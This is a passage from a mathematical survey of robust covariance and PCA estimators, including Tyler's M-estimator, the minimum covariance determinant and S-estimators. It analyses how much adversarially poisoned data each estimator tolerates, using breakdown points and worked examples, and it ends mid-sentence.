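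When less than 25% of the data is poisoned, the adversary again does the most damage by placing the poison on a diagonal. The largest rotation θ that poison mixed into the data can cause satisfies sin 2θ = 3ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the poisoned fraction. This rotation is 4.5° at 5% poison, 9.7° at 10% and 24° at 20%. Ordinary PCA rotated by 30° at 5% poison, even when all the poison lay within distance 7.

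Strong breakdown, in which every direction of the poisoned subspace is perpendicular to the clean one, takes more poison than ordinary breakdown. Han and colleagues prove a lower bound for it that replaces the single eigenvalue gap with an average. They subtract the largest dropped eigenvalue from the largest kept one, the second largest dropped from the second largest kept, and so on, then average the first d₀ differences, using whichever d₀ ≤ d gives the highest value. For four measurements with variances 25, 25, 5 and 1, and d = 2, the differences before clipping are 20 and 24, so the bound for ordinary breakdown uses 20 and the bound for strong breakdown uses their average, 22. In simulations on Gaussian data with these variances, the strong bound was higher than the ordinary one at every radius, and the difference widened as r shrank.

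Keeping more components lowers the guarantee against ordinary breakdown. The clipped eigenvalues add up to at most r², so the dth largest is at most r²/d and g is at most 1/d. If winsorized PCA keeps ten components, its guaranteed breakdown point is therefore at most 5%.

### Distance from the true subspace

To bound the error as well as the shift, Han and colleagues assume that the clean data are elliptical. The expected sine of the angle between the estimate and the true subspace is then at most

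$$\frac{2r^2\varepsilon}{\lambda_d^{(r)}-\lambda_{d+1}^{(r)}}+\frac{256\,r^2\lambda_1}{p\,\lambda_p\big(\lambda_d^{(r)}-\lambda_{d+1}^{(r)}\big)}\max\Big(\sqrt{p/n},\,p/n\Big),$$

where the superscript marks eigenvalues of the clipped distribution and the others belong to the original one. The first term comes from the poison. More data do not reduce it. The second is sampling error and vanishes as n grows. If the data have tails as light as a Gaussian's, a second version of the theorem stops this term from growing with r².

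The theorem assumes that the surviving clean points are independent draws, an assumption that fails if a replacement adversary chose which points to delete. The same bound still holds against that adversary. Replacing εn points changes the clipped covariance of the n original clean points by at most εr², and the sampling term then applies to those n points, which are independent.

The second term gives a useful rate, but its constant of 256 makes its numerical value nearly useless. In the running example, with r set to the median distance of the clean points, even the light-tailed version stays above 1, the largest value a sine can take, until n exceeds two million. The actual sampling error of the direction at n = 1,000 is about 1.5°.

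### Choosing the radius

A small radius reduces the adversary's influence but discards information from the clean points. The table shows both effects in the running example, for a known centre and a radius fixed in advance. The last column gives the sampling variance of the ordinary first component as a percentage of the clipped one's, on clean Gaussian data. At 44%, the clipped estimate needs 2.25 times as many points for the same accuracy.

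| Radius r | Clipped variances | Guaranteed breakdown point | Flip by mixed-in poison | Efficiency on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 0.67, 0.33 (unit sphere) | 16.7% | 25% | 44% |
| 1.74 (median distance) | 1.55, 0.61 | 15.5% | 23.7% | 65% |
| 3.5 | 3.39, 0.96 | 9.9% | 16.5% | 92% |
| 7 | 4.00, 1.00 | 3.1% | 5.8% | 100% |

Clipping points at the median distance is only slightly less robust than projecting them all onto a sphere, and it recovers much of the accuracy that projection loses. If the clipping radius is so large that almost no points are clipped, the estimate loses nearly all its protection against poisoning.

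Han and colleagues simulated 200 points in 100 dimensions, with variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the others. In the poisoned runs, they replaced ten of these with points two million units out along the second axis. The clean points came from either a Gaussian or a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has finite variance but frequent extreme values. The error was the average sine of the angle between the estimated and true first principal components. On clean Gaussian data, a larger clipping radius reduced the error slightly. On clean t data, it raised the error to about 0.19, because the distribution's own extreme points act like mild poison. With the ten outliers, the error rose steeply at large radii for both distributions and approached 1 for the t data. The best radius in both poisoned cases was small but not zero.

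In another simulation by the same team, on two-dimensional Gaussian data with variances 25 and 1, the angle stayed small until the amount of poison neared the guaranteed breakdown point, then rose quickly towards 90°. The outliers lay exactly on the second axis, so an adversary with the same amount of poison could cause larger angles than those measured before the rise.

### The cost of many dimensions

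Han and colleagues let the radius grow as r = p^(1/2+β), where p is the dimension, while almost all the eigenvalues of the covariance stay constant. The poison term then grows in proportion to p^(1+2β)ε if β is positive, and to pε if β is zero or negative. The error bound therefore grows linearly with the dimension even with the best radius.

Part of this growth is real, not a defect of the proof. A clean point with variance near 1 in each of p dimensions has length about √p, spread over all p directions, while a poisoned point of the same length can lie entirely along one. If the running example is extended to p = 100 by adding 98 measurements with variance 1, the largest eigenvalue of the spatial sign covariance is about 0.037 and the others are about 0.010, so g is 0.027. Poison along the second axis then makes that axis the top component once it reaches 2.6% of the data, compared with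 25% in the original example. At p = 1,000 the threshold is 0.3%. The poisoned points need not be longer than the clean ones, so checking distances would not detect them.

Accuracy on clean data, by contrast, improves with the dimension p. Dürre and colleagues estimated correlations from spatial signs on simulated Gaussian data and found a sampling variance twice that of the ordinary correlation at p = 2, 1.2 times at p = 10 and equal to it at p = 50. They suspected that this gain comes with a loss of robustness, and the flip points above support this.

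The dimension matters less if the leading eigenvalues grow with it, because g then shrinks more slowly. Han and colleagues tested this with up to 4,000 dimensions and 32,000 points, keeping two components and planting two distant outliers. When the two leading variances grew with √p, the losses tended to zero and were smaller at every radius than with constant variances. The smallest radius was best for the t data. For Gaussian data, a radius of √p did as well as the smallest, while √(p log p) was too large to limit the outliers' influence at the lower dimensions. Losses also fell as p grew with constant variances, but the design favored this because pε fell from 1 to 1/4.

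### Finding the centre and the radius in poisoned data

All these bounds assume that the analyst knows the centre and has fixed r beforehand. In practice the analyst estimates both from the poisoned data, and a careless choice undoes the protection. Suppose that the analyst centres the running example on the ordinary mean. One poisoned point among 1,000, placed at (0, 10000), moves the mean by 10 along the second axis. From this centre, all the clean points lie in nearly the same direction, so spherical PCA returns the second axis and its breakdown point is again 1/n.

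The usual remedy is the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. It tolerates poisoning of just under half the data, and Dürre and colleagues note that the spatial signs measured from it average to zero. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw start from the spatial median, move the centre to the average of the half of the points nearest to it, and repeat this step a few times. The breakdown point stays at about one half.

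Another approach avoids a centre by taking the spatial signs of the differences between all pairs of points. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) notes that the version with a centre takes less computation. The centred version is also harder to poison, because in the pairwise version one bad point spoils every pair that contains it. If a fraction ε of the points is poisoned, only (1 − ε)² of the pairs are clean. In the running example, an adversary who spreads its points far apart along the second axis makes all the remaining pairs point that way, and the top component switches to that axis when (1 − ε)² falls to 3/4. This takes 13.4% poison, compared with 25% for the centred version.

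Leyder and colleagues set the radius to the median distance from the centre, which stays bounded until half the points are poisoned. A radius set at the 95th percentile of the distances would grow without limit once the adversary held more than 5% of the data. In the running example, 10% of distant poison still raises the median from 1.74 to 1.90, which changes every clean point that the analyst clips. Because the radius moves, the flip comes at about 22% poison instead of 23.7%. At very small amounts of poison, the moving radius has no effect on the directions of elliptical data, because by symmetry it contributes nothing to their influence function.

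### Clipping or deleting

With a robust centre and the median distance as radius, the largest eigenvalue of the clipped covariance stays bounded until about half the data are poisoned. Leyder and colleagues prove this and, on that basis, call the method robust up to 50% contamination. The bound guarantees little about directions, as their own simulations show. They kept three principal components of 100 Gaussian points with variances 8, 4, 2 and 1, and shifted the outliers along the fourth axis. Both spherical and winsorized PCA failed at 10% poison, with the estimated subspace containing a direction nearly perpendicular to the true subspace. The relative gap explains the failure, because the third and fourth eigenvalues of the spatial sign covariance differ by only about 0.07 here. Distant poison on the fourth axis therefore overcomes the third at roughly 7%.

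Rules that delete distant points did much better in the same test. One of them, which Raymaekers and Rousseeuw call Ball, keeps only the half of the points nearest to the centre. On the low-dimensional Gaussian data, it matched a slower, established robust method when 10% or 20% of the data was poisoned, but it was the least accurate of the rules on clean data.

The outliers in that test lay well beyond the cutoff, where deletion removes their influence entirely, but an adversary who knows the rule would put poison just inside it. In the running example, deleting everything beyond the median distance of 1.74 leaves a nearly round cloud, whose contributions to the variance are 0.38 and 0.27 along the two axes. Poison just inside the cutoff on the second axis overcomes that difference at about 3.5%, compared with 23.7% for clipping at the same radius. Leyder and colleagues measured a related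 weakness, the largest effect that a small amount of poison can have on the first component, per unit of poison. On Gaussian data with variances 1 and 0.5, it is 2.9 for spherical PCA, 3.1 for winsorizing and 29 for Ball.

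## Tyler's and Maronna's M-estimators

Spherical PCA compresses the variances of elliptical data, so that 4 and 1 in the running example come out in the ratio 2 to 1. An estimator that David Tyler proposed in 1987 removes this distortion. Like spherical PCA, it ignores how far out a point lies, but it measures each point's length against the estimated matrix itself. For data centred on zero, Tyler's estimate is the matrix V that solves

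$$V=\frac{p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i x_i^\top}{x_i^\top V^{-1}x_i},\qquad \operatorname{tr}V=p .$$

The denominator is the squared Mahalanobis distance of xᵢ under V. Doubling a point's distance from the centre multiplies both numerator and denominator by four, so only its direction matters. The equation determines V only up to a constant factor, which the trace condition fixes. Statisticians call V a scatter matrix. It is proportional to the covariance when one exists, and it remains meaningful when heavy tails make the variance infinite.

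The equation holds when the points, after being transformed by V^(−1/2) and scaled to unit length, have spatial sign covariance I/p, so their variance is equal in every direction. Tyler's estimator therefore gives the linear transformation that balances the directions of the data. This makes it affine equivariant, meaning that a linear transformation of the data transforms the estimate correspondingly. Spherical PCA lacks this property because stretching one axis changes the points' lengths unequally.

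### A maximum-likelihood estimate for directions

Cederberg (2026), in *Tyler's M-estimator Through the Lens Of Convex-Concave Programming*, derives the estimator from likelihood. If x is Gaussian with covariance V, its direction u = x/‖x‖ has a density proportional to det(V)^(−1/2) (uᵀV⁻¹u)^(−p/2). Maximising the likelihood of the observed directions means minimising

$$\log\det V+\frac{p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(x_i^\top V^{-1}x_i\big),$$

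and setting the derivative with respect to V⁻¹ to zero gives Tyler's equation. The derivation starts from Gaussian data but covers every elliptical distribution. Delmas (2025), in *Background on real and complex elliptically symmetric distributions*, writes an elliptical point as a random length times a linear image of a uniformly random direction, and the length cancels. On clean elliptical data, the behaviour of the estimate does not depend on how heavy the tails are.

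The equation has V on both sides, so the usual algorithm inserts the current guess on the right, computes a new V, rescales it and repeats. Starting from the identity, the first step returns the spatial sign covariance times p, and later steps undo its compression of the eigenvalue ratios. On the running example's clean data, each step takes a guess with eigenvalue ratio r to one with ratio √(4r), so the ratio goes 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and approaches the true value of 4.

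No step of the iteration can increase the objective. The logarithm lies below its tangents, so replacing each logarithm by its tangent at the current guess gives an upper bound that touches the objective there. The next guess minimises this bound, which amounts to a weighted Gaussian fit. Zhang (2012), in *Robust subspace recovery by Tyler's M-estimator*, uses this argument and shows that the objective is convex along suitable curves joining any two positive definite matrices, so it has only one minimum up to scale. Cederberg proves the first global convergence bound, an error of order 1/k after k steps. For elliptical data, *Optimal Bounds for Tyler's M-Estimator for Elliptical Distributions* (2025) proves that the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step once n is at least a constant multiple of p.

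Ricardo Maronna's older class of estimators, from 1976, keeps some information about distance. It replaces the weight p/s, where s = xᵀV⁻¹x, by a more general function:

$$V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w\big(x_i^\top V^{-1}x_i\big)\,x_ix_i^\top .$$

The weight w(s) must not increase with s, while s·w(s) must not decrease and must stay below some limit κ. One example is the maximum-likelihood estimate for a multivariate t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, which has w(s) = (p + ν)/(s + ν) and κ = p + ν. As ν goes to zero, the weight approaches Tyler's. *On the convergence of Maronna's M-estimators of scatter* (2014) obtains Tyler's estimator, properly scaled, as such a limit of Maronna's class.

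### When a solution exists

Suppose a k-dimensional subspace contains a share q of the points. The transformation by V^(−1/2) maps those points into another k-dimensional subspace. The balanced unit vectors have variance 1/p in each direction, so their total variance in this new subspace is k/p, of which the points inside it contribute q. A solution therefore requires q ≤ k/p. If q = k/p, the other points contribute nothing, so after the transformation they must all be perpendicular to the new subspace.

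Dümbgen and Tyler (2005), in *On the Breakdown Properties of Some Multivariate M-Functionals*, state the exact conditions, for data with no point exactly at the centre:

- If every proper subspace of dimension k holds a share below k/p, there is exactly one solution up to scale.
- If some subspace holds exactly k/p, a solution can exist only if all the remaining points lie in a second subspace that meets the first only at zero.
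- If some subspace holds more than k/p, there is no solution.

Four points in the plane, two on each axis, illustrate the boundary case. Each axis holds exactly half the points, and every diagonal matrix with positive entries solves Tyler's equation, so the data do not determine the ratio of the two variances.

If clean data come from a distribution with a density, then with probability one no subspace of dimension k < p contains more than k points, so the first condition holds whenever n > p. Real data sometimes violate this condition. If one of 100 measurements is zero in 99.5% of the rows, those rows lie in a 99-dimensional subspace, where the limit is 99% of the rows, so Tyler's estimate does not exist even without an attack.

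### Why so little poison suffices

An adversary can violate the condition by placing poison on one line through the centre, where the limit is 1/p. Dümbgen and Tyler prove that the breakdown point is exactly 1/p under Huber contamination if the clean distribution gives no weight to any proper subspace. If the n clean points are in general position, a replacement adversary needs ⌈n/p⌉ − 1 points, placed on the line through the centre and a surviving clean point. With 100 measurements and 10,000 points, that is 99 points, which can lie at ordinary distances from the centre.

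The mechanism is a feedback. Let the clean data be spherical Gaussian and the poison lie on a line with direction u, and let a be the estimated variance along u when the other variances are scaled to 1. A poisoned point at distance t has the squared Mahalanobis distance t²/a, so its term in Tyler's sum is pa/n along u, whatever t is. The poison's contribution thus grows in proportion to the variance that it has already created:

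$$a=p\varepsilon\,a+(1-\varepsilon)c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,c}{1-p\varepsilon}.$$

The factor c depends on the clean points and lies between 1 and p/(p − 3) for p > 3. At p = 100, a poison fraction of 0.5% doubles the estimated variance along u, 0.9% multiplies it by about ten, and at 1% the estimate no longer exists.

Dümbgen and Tyler found that poison causes breakdown only when it concentrates near a low-dimensional subspace. If the adversary's points do not gather near any subspace of dimension below r, the breakdown point rises to r/p. At p = 100, poison spread evenly over a 50-dimensional subspace must make up half the data to cause breakdown. Dispersed outliers pose little risk of breakdown, however distant they are, but a poisoner has no reason to disperse them.

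An adversary needs less poison when some clean points already lie in the target subspace. If a share q of the clean points lies in a subspace of dimension k, the total share there reaches the limit k/p when poison placed in that subspace makes up a fraction (k/p − q)/(1 − q) of the mixed data. With p = 100 and 0.6% of the clean points on one line, about 0.4% of poison is enough.

Maronna's class has a slightly lower breakdown point than Tyler's estimator. A distant poisoned point contributes κa/n along u, compared with pa/n in Tyler's equation, so poison on one line makes the estimate explode at ε = 1/κ. A smaller κ would raise this limit, but the equation also requires the average of s·w(s) over the data to equal p. Poison at the centre contributes nothing to that average, so the other points must supply it, which is impossible once (1 − ε)κ falls below p, or equivalently once ε exceeds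 1 − p/κ. The first limit falls as κ grows and the second rises. They meet at κ = p + 1, so no member of the class can have a breakdown point above 1/(p + 1). The second limit does not apply to Tyler's estimator, which leaves out any point that lies exactly at the centre.

Tyler showed in a 1986 technical report, now available as *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter* (2014), that Maronna's upper bounds are the exact breakdown points. For the t estimators, which can estimate the centre together with the scatter, Dümbgen and Tyler obtain a breakdown point of 1/(p + ν) when ν is a whole number. Setting ν = 1 attains Maronna's limit. Larger values give more weight to distant points, and as ν grows the estimator approaches the ordinary covariance and its breakdown point goes to zero.

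### The slope at zero poison

Dümbgen and Tyler show that the shift is bounded when the poisoned fraction is below 1/p. Their proof uses a compactness argument and gives no numerical constant, so it does not provide a Lipschitz bound that an analyst could apply. The slope at zero poison can be computed exactly, and any Lipschitz constant must be at least that large.

Take spherical clean data, for which the estimate is the identity, and mix in a fraction ε of poison in direction u. Write the new estimate as V = I + εA, where A has trace zero. To first order, a clean point with direction s now has the weight 1 + ε sᵀAs relative to its old one. For uniformly random directions, the average of ssᵀ(sᵀAs) is 2A/(p(p + 2)). Inserting this into Tyler's equation and collecting the terms of order ε gives

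$$A=-I+\frac{2}{p+2}A+p\,uu^\top ,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad A=(p+2)\Big(uu^\top-\frac{I}{p}\Big).$$

The term −I comes from the clean points that the poison displaces, p·uuᵀ from the poison itself, and the middle term from reweighting the remaining clean points. Without the middle term, A would be p times the poison's influence on the spatial sign covariance. The reweighting enlarges the first-order shift by a factor of (p + 2)/p.

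The influence is bounded because it does not depend on the poison's distance, but it grows with the dimension. At p = 100, 0.1% poison raises the estimated variance along u by about 10%. By affine equivariance, the result extends to elliptical clean data by whitening the data, applying the formula and transforming back.

The same formula gives the estimator's efficiency on clean data. Each clean point contributes its influence divided by n, and the mean square of an off-diagonal entry of A is (p + 2)/p, compared with 1 for the ordinary covariance of Gaussian data. Tyler's estimator therefore needs twice as many Gaussian points as the ordinary covariance to reach the same accuracy at p = 2, but only 2% more at p = 100. In the running example, its efficiency for the first component is 50%, compared with 44% for spherical PCA. Zhang also reports Tyler's proof that no other estimator of the scatter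 matrix has a smaller maximum asymptotic variance over elliptical distributions.

Those are large-sample statements for a fixed p. Romanov, Kur and Nadler (2023), in *Tyler's and Maronna's M-estimators*, treat finite samples in which n is a constant multiple of p, with n > p for the unregularized estimators. They assume light tails but not elliptical symmetry. For Tyler's estimator and data with independent sub-Gaussian measurements (tails as light as a Gaussian's), up to a linear transformation, the chance that any of the n suitably scaled weights differs from 1 by more than δ is at most

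$$C n^2\exp\!\big(-c\,\min\{n\delta^2,\sqrt n\}\big).$$

Tyler's estimate on such data is then close to a rescaled ordinary covariance. The constants C and c are not explicit and depend on p/n. The theorem covers only clean data, so it describes the estimate before an adversary poisons the data but not how far the poisoning can move it.

### The running example

In the plane, the feedback has an exact solution. Dividing the running example's first coordinate by 2 makes the clean data spherical, and the poison stays on the second axis. There the factor a satisfies

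$$\varepsilon+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\sqrt a}=\frac12,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a=\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}.$$

Transforming back gives estimated variances in the ratio 4 to a. The top component flips to the second axis when a = 4, which happens at ε = 1/4, and the estimator breaks down at ε = 1/2. The table also shows the largest rotation the adversary can cause when ε < 1/4, which it achieves by placing all its poison in the worst single direction.

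| Poisoned fraction ε | Second variance, with the first scaled to 4 | Largest rotation, Tyler | Largest rotation, spherical PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 | 4.0° | 4.5° |
| 10% | 1.56 | 8.7° | 9.7° |
| 20% | 2.78 | 23° | 24° |
| 25% | 4 | flips | flips |
| 40% | 25 | 90° | 90° |
| 49% | 2,500 | 90° | 90° |

Spherical PCA flips at exactly the same 25%. At the flip, the two estimated variances are equal, so in the plane V must be the identity. Substituting V = I into Tyler's equation gives a spatial sign covariance of I/2, which is the condition for a tie in spherical PCA. The two methods therefore tie on the same data sets, whatever the adversary did, and a replacement adversary can flip Tyler's first component with the same 16.8% as for spherical PCA.

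In higher dimensions, two eigenvalues can be equal while the others differ, and the argument fails. With 98 further measurements of variance 1, spherical PCA flips at 2.6% poison. Tyler's estimator flips at about 0.75%, when the feedback has multiplied the second variance by four. Above 2.6%, spherical PCA gives the wrong first component but its covariance stays bounded, whereas Tyler's estimate ceases to exist at 1%.

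### Pairs instead of a centre

Tyler's equation needs a known centre. Dümbgen removed this requirement in 1998 by applying the equation to the differences between pairs of distinct points. If the measured variables are independent of each other, the resulting matrix estimate is approximately diagonal in large samples, whether or not the data are elliptical.

Symmetrizing lowers the breakdown point to 1 − √(1 − 1/p), which lies between 1/(2p) and 1/p. An adversary that spreads its points far out along one line corrupts every pair containing a poisoned point, as with the pairwise spatial signs. The estimator breaks down when the share of such pairs, 1 − (1 − ε)², reaches 1/p. At p = 100, this takes poisoning 0.5% of the data.

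The attack has to be more elaborate than before. Dümbgen and Tyler show that the poisoned points must go off to infinity, gather near a subspace and avoid coinciding with one another, since the difference between identical points is zero. If the poison has to stay within a bounded region, the differences between clean and poisoned points scatter in all directions, and only the differences between two poisoned points lie along the line. Those pairs make up a fraction ε² of the total, so the breakdown point becomes √(1/p), or 10% at p = 100. An analyst who can discard extremely distant points before pairing the rest can therefore tolerate twenty times as much poison as in the worst case. Such screening does not help Tyler's original estimator, which never uses the distances.

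In the running example, the symmetrized estimator breaks down at 29.3%. Its first component flips at 13.4%, the same point as for the pairwise spatial signs, because the tie argument also applies to the differences.

### Recovering a subspace

When the clean points lie on an unknown d-dimensional subspace, the collapse of Tyler's estimator can reveal that subspace. Zhang proves that the iteration finds the subspace if more than a fraction d/p of all points lie on it and the points are otherwise in general position. The estimates converge to a singular matrix whose range is the subspace. In the proof, the weights of the N₁ points on the subspace grow relative to those of the N₀ others by a factor of at least N₁(p − d)/(N₀d) per step. With 120 points on a 5-dimensional subspace of a 10-dimensional space and 100 off it, this bound is 1.2.

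Zhang tested this with d = 5 and 100 outliers. In 10 dimensions the theory requires more than 100 inliers, and recovery was exact above that number. In 50 dimensions the paper gives the threshold as 10 inliers and attributes a small error at 11 to slow convergence. But 11 of 111 points is 9.9%, below the required 10%, so the theorem does not guarantee recovery there. In an image test, the data were 32 pictures of one person's face and 400 unrelated pictures, each with 400 pixels, and the target was a 9-dimensional subspace. The faces made up 7.4% of the data, well above the 2.25% threshold. Tyler's subspace fitted 32 further pictures of the same person better than that of S-Reaper, a competing method, and took 4.4 seconds to compute, compared with 40 for S-Reaper.

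Noise makes the matrix unstable. If eight of ten points in three dimensions lie on a plane, moving one of the eight off the plane by any amount abruptly changes the limit of the iteration, because only the other seven then determine it. But the recovered plane moves only in proportion to the noise.

The theorem assumes outliers in general position, but an adversary can place them elsewhere. Suppose that 600 clean points lie on a plane in ten dimensions, three times the required share, and the adversary adds 400 points on one line outside the plane. All the data now lie in a three-dimensional space. Recovering the plane within that space requires two thirds of the points to lie on it, but only 60% do. The line requires one third and has 40%, so running the iteration there returns the adversary's line. By the exact condition of Liu and colleagues, the data still determine the plane, but their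 general algorithm searches over subsets of the points. Zhang cites a result by Hardt and Moitra that makes such a gap between what the data determine and what can be computed efficiently plausible. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can recover the subspace in general when its share of the points falls below d/p.

### What regularization changes

Adding a multiple of the identity keeps the estimate from becoming singular. The regularized Tyler estimator solves

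$$V=\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\cdot\frac{p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{x_ix_i^\top}{x_i^\top V^{-1}x_i}+\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}I .$$

*Regularized M-estimators of scatter matrix* (Ollila and Tyler, 2014) proves that a unique solution exists for every data set if α exceeds p − 1. For data in general position, it is enough that α is positive and exceeds p/n − 1, so the method also works when there are fewer points than measurements per point.

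With α > p − 1 the estimate cannot break down, a result that *Robust and Resistant Regularized Covariance Matrices* (2023) proves for a wider family. The reason takes one line here. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, xxᵀ/(xᵀV⁻¹x) never exceeds V in any direction, so the variance of V in any direction is at most p/(1 + α) times itself plus α/(1 + α). Every eigenvalue therefore lies between

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha-p},$$

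whatever the data. The bounds also show the cost. At p = 100 and α = 200 they are 0.995 and 1.98, so no data set, clean or poisoned, can produce variances that differ by more than a factor of two. One might suspect that the immunity comes only from the added identity matrix. The 2023 paper adjusts for that contribution and finds that the adjusted estimators still have the breakdown properties of the spatial sign covariance.

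Regularization does not protect the principal components in the running example. At 25% poison the spatial sign covariance is I/2, so V = I solves the regularized equation for every α. The first component therefore still flips at 25%, although the covariance can no longer break down.

Nikai, Goto and Tsukuda (2026), in *Robust M-Estimation of Scatter Matrices via Precision Structure Shrinkage*, regularize the inverse of V instead, prompted by the poor results of Tyler's estimator on clustered outliers. They replace V⁻¹ inside the weights of Maronna's equation by V⁻¹ + αI. Since w(s) is at most κ/s, each term of the sum is then at most κ/α in any direction, and the largest eigenvalue can never exceed κ/α. Only implosion remains, through poison at the centre. The breakdown point, under the convention in which the adversary adds points, lies between

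$$1-\frac p\kappa-\frac{p-1}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\frac p\kappa .$$

For t weights with ν = p, κ is 2p. With 100 measurements per point and 10,000 clean points, the breakdown point with shrinkage is between 49% and 50%, compared with 0.5% for the same weights without shrinkage.

The shrinkage parameter α does not appear in this result, so the breakdown point is the same for α close to zero as for large α, even though the estimator is then almost the ordinary M-estimator. If the clean data are spherical with variance 1, distant poison on one line makes up 1% of the data, and α = 0.01, the estimated variance along that line is about 100. The estimate has not broken down, but it is useless for most purposes. In their experiments, Nikai and colleagues also use Tyler's weight, for which κ = p. The upper bound is then zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the version they tested.

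## The minimum covariance determinant and other estimators that survive almost half the data being poisoned

Tyler's and Maronna's estimators give every point some weight, so poison amounting to a share 1/p of the data, placed on one line, breaks them. Other estimators leave out part of the data. The best known is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. The analyst chooses h between n/2 and n, and the MCD finds the h points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The square root of the determinant is proportional to the volume of the ellipsoid that the covariance describes, so these are the h most tightly packed points. Their mean estimates the centre, and their covariance, multiplied by a constant c₀, estimates Σ.

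The constant is needed because the most central points spread less than the whole data set. For Gaussian data and α = h/n, Hubert and colleagues give it as

$$c_0=\frac{\alpha}{F_{p+2}(q_\alpha)},$$

where q_α is the α-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom and F_{p+2} is the distribution function with p + 2. In the running example with h = n/2, the central half of the clean data has variances of 1.23 and 0.31. Here c₀ is 3.26, which brings them back to 4 and 1. The MCD is affine equivariant, because a linear map multiplies the determinant of every subset's covariance by the same number and so leaves the ranking unchanged.

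### Why the MCD withstands so much poison

If the adversary replaces at most n − h points, at least h clean points survive, and the MCD could choose any h of them. The clean data have finitely many subsets of size h, so the determinants of their covariance matrices have a largest value D. The MCD's determinant is therefore at most D, wherever the adversary puts the poisoned points.

A bounded determinant still allows one eigenvalue to be huge if another is tiny, so the argument also needs a lower bound on the eigenvalues. Every subset of h points contains at least h − m clean ones. If h − m is at least p + 1, and no p + 1 clean points lie on a common hyperplane, there is a c > 0 such that every subset has variance at least c in every direction. Since the determinant is at most D, the largest eigenvalue is at most D/c^(p−1). The poisoned points therefore cannot make the estimate's eigenvalues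 arbitrarily large or push them to zero.

The adversary wins when either step fails. With n − h + 1 distant poisoned points, every subset of size h contains at least one of them. With h − p points, the adversary can fill up the hyperplane through p clean points until it holds h points, and the determinant is then zero. The breakdown point is therefore

$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{\min(n-h+1,\;h-p)}{n}.$$

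For n = 1,000, p = 100 and h = 750, the MCD withstands 250 replaced points and breaks down at 251. The breakdown point is highest at h = ⌊(n + p + 1)/2⌋, where it equals ⌊(n − p + 1)/2⌋/n, or 45% in this case.

No affine-equivariant estimator can withstand the corruption of m = ⌊(n − p + 1)/2⌋ of n points in p dimensions, a limit that goes back to *Asymptotic Behaviour of S-Estimates of Multivariate Location Parameters and Dispersion Matrices* (Davies, 1987). To see why, pick p clean points, which define a hyperplane, and split the other n − p points into groups A and B of at most m points each. The adversary moves the points of group A away from the hyperplane, multiplying their distances from it by a factor s. If the estimator does not break down at m points, its estimate stays bounded as s grows.

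Shrinking the whole poisoned data set back towards the hyperplane by the same factor returns group A to its clean position and leaves the p points on the hyperplane where they are, so only group B is out of place. The shrunken data set also differs from the clean one in at most m points, so its estimated variance perpendicular to the hyperplane stays above some positive constant. By affine equivariance, the estimated variance for the poisoned data is s² times that for the shrunken data, so it grows without limit as s increases. The estimator therefore breaks down at m points.

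Both results assume that the clean points are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than p of them. Repeated values in recorded data can violate this condition, as with Tyler's estimator. If k clean points share a hyperplane, the MCD's breakdown point falls to min(n − h + 1, h − k)/n. Suppose one measurement is zero in 600 of 1,000 rows. An MCD with h = 501 then has a determinant of zero even without an attack, and the best choice, h = 800, gives a breakdown point of 20%. The maximum breakdown point is also much lower against an adversary who alters single entries.

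### The price in accuracy, and how reweighting lowers it

An MCD that uses half the data is inefficient when the data are clean. According to Hubert and colleagues, its variance estimates for Gaussian data are 6% efficient at p = 2, so it needs about 17 times as many points as the ordinary covariance for the same accuracy. At p = 10 the efficiency is 20.5%. Setting h = 0.75n raises these efficiencies to 26.2% and 45.9% but lowers the breakdown point to 25%.

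Most software therefore adds a second step. It computes every point's Mahalanobis distance from the raw MCD estimate, drops the points beyond a cutoff that 97.5% of Gaussian points would fall within, and takes the rescaled covariance of the rest. For h = n/2 this raises the efficiency to 45.5% at p = 2 and to 82% at p = 10. *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices* (Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw, 1991) shows that such a step preserves the breakdown point. As long as the raw estimate stays bounded, the second step keeps only points within a bounded region.

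### Other estimators with the same ceiling

The minimum volume ellipsoid (MVE), also introduced by Rousseeuw, is the smallest ellipsoid that covers at least h points. Van Aelst and Rousseeuw, in *Minimum Volume Ellipsoid*, give it the same breakdown formula as the MCD and apply it to nine measurements of 677 metal parts for television sets made by Philips. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances showed no serious anomaly, but distances from the MVE showed that the first 100 parts came from an unstable process and that parts 491 to 565 formed a strongly deviating group. The MVE's sampling error shrinks only as n^(−1/3), more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2), so its efficiency relative to the ordinary covariance tends to zero. Reweighting improves its accuracy in finite samples but not this rate.

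S-estimators are a smoothed version of the MVE. They minimise det C subject to the average of ρ(dᵢ) equalling a constant b, where dᵢ is the Mahalanobis distance of point i under C and the loss ρ rises with distance until it levels off at a cutoff. If ρ instead jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff, the estimator is the MVE. In large samples the breakdown point is the smaller of r and 1 − r, where r is b divided by the maximum of ρ.

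S-estimators usually use one loss function, rescaled for each dimension. *Robustness properties of S-estimators of multivariate location and shape in high dimension* (Rocke, 1996) found that the breakdown point of such an estimator can approach 50% while the estimator fails to reject points far from the main mass of the data. A breakdown point of one half requires the average loss to be half the maximum, and Tukey's biweight, a common loss, reaches half its maximum at about 45% of its cutoff. At p = 100, clean Gaussian points nearly all lie close to distance 10 from the center, so the cutoff has to be near 22. A poisoned point at distance 15, which no clean point would reach, still gets nearly half the weight of an ordinary one.

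MM-estimators separate the two demands of robustness and accuracy. Lopuhaä (2025), in *Multivariate MM-estimators with auxiliary Scale for Linear Models with Structured Covariance Matrices*, defines them in three stages:

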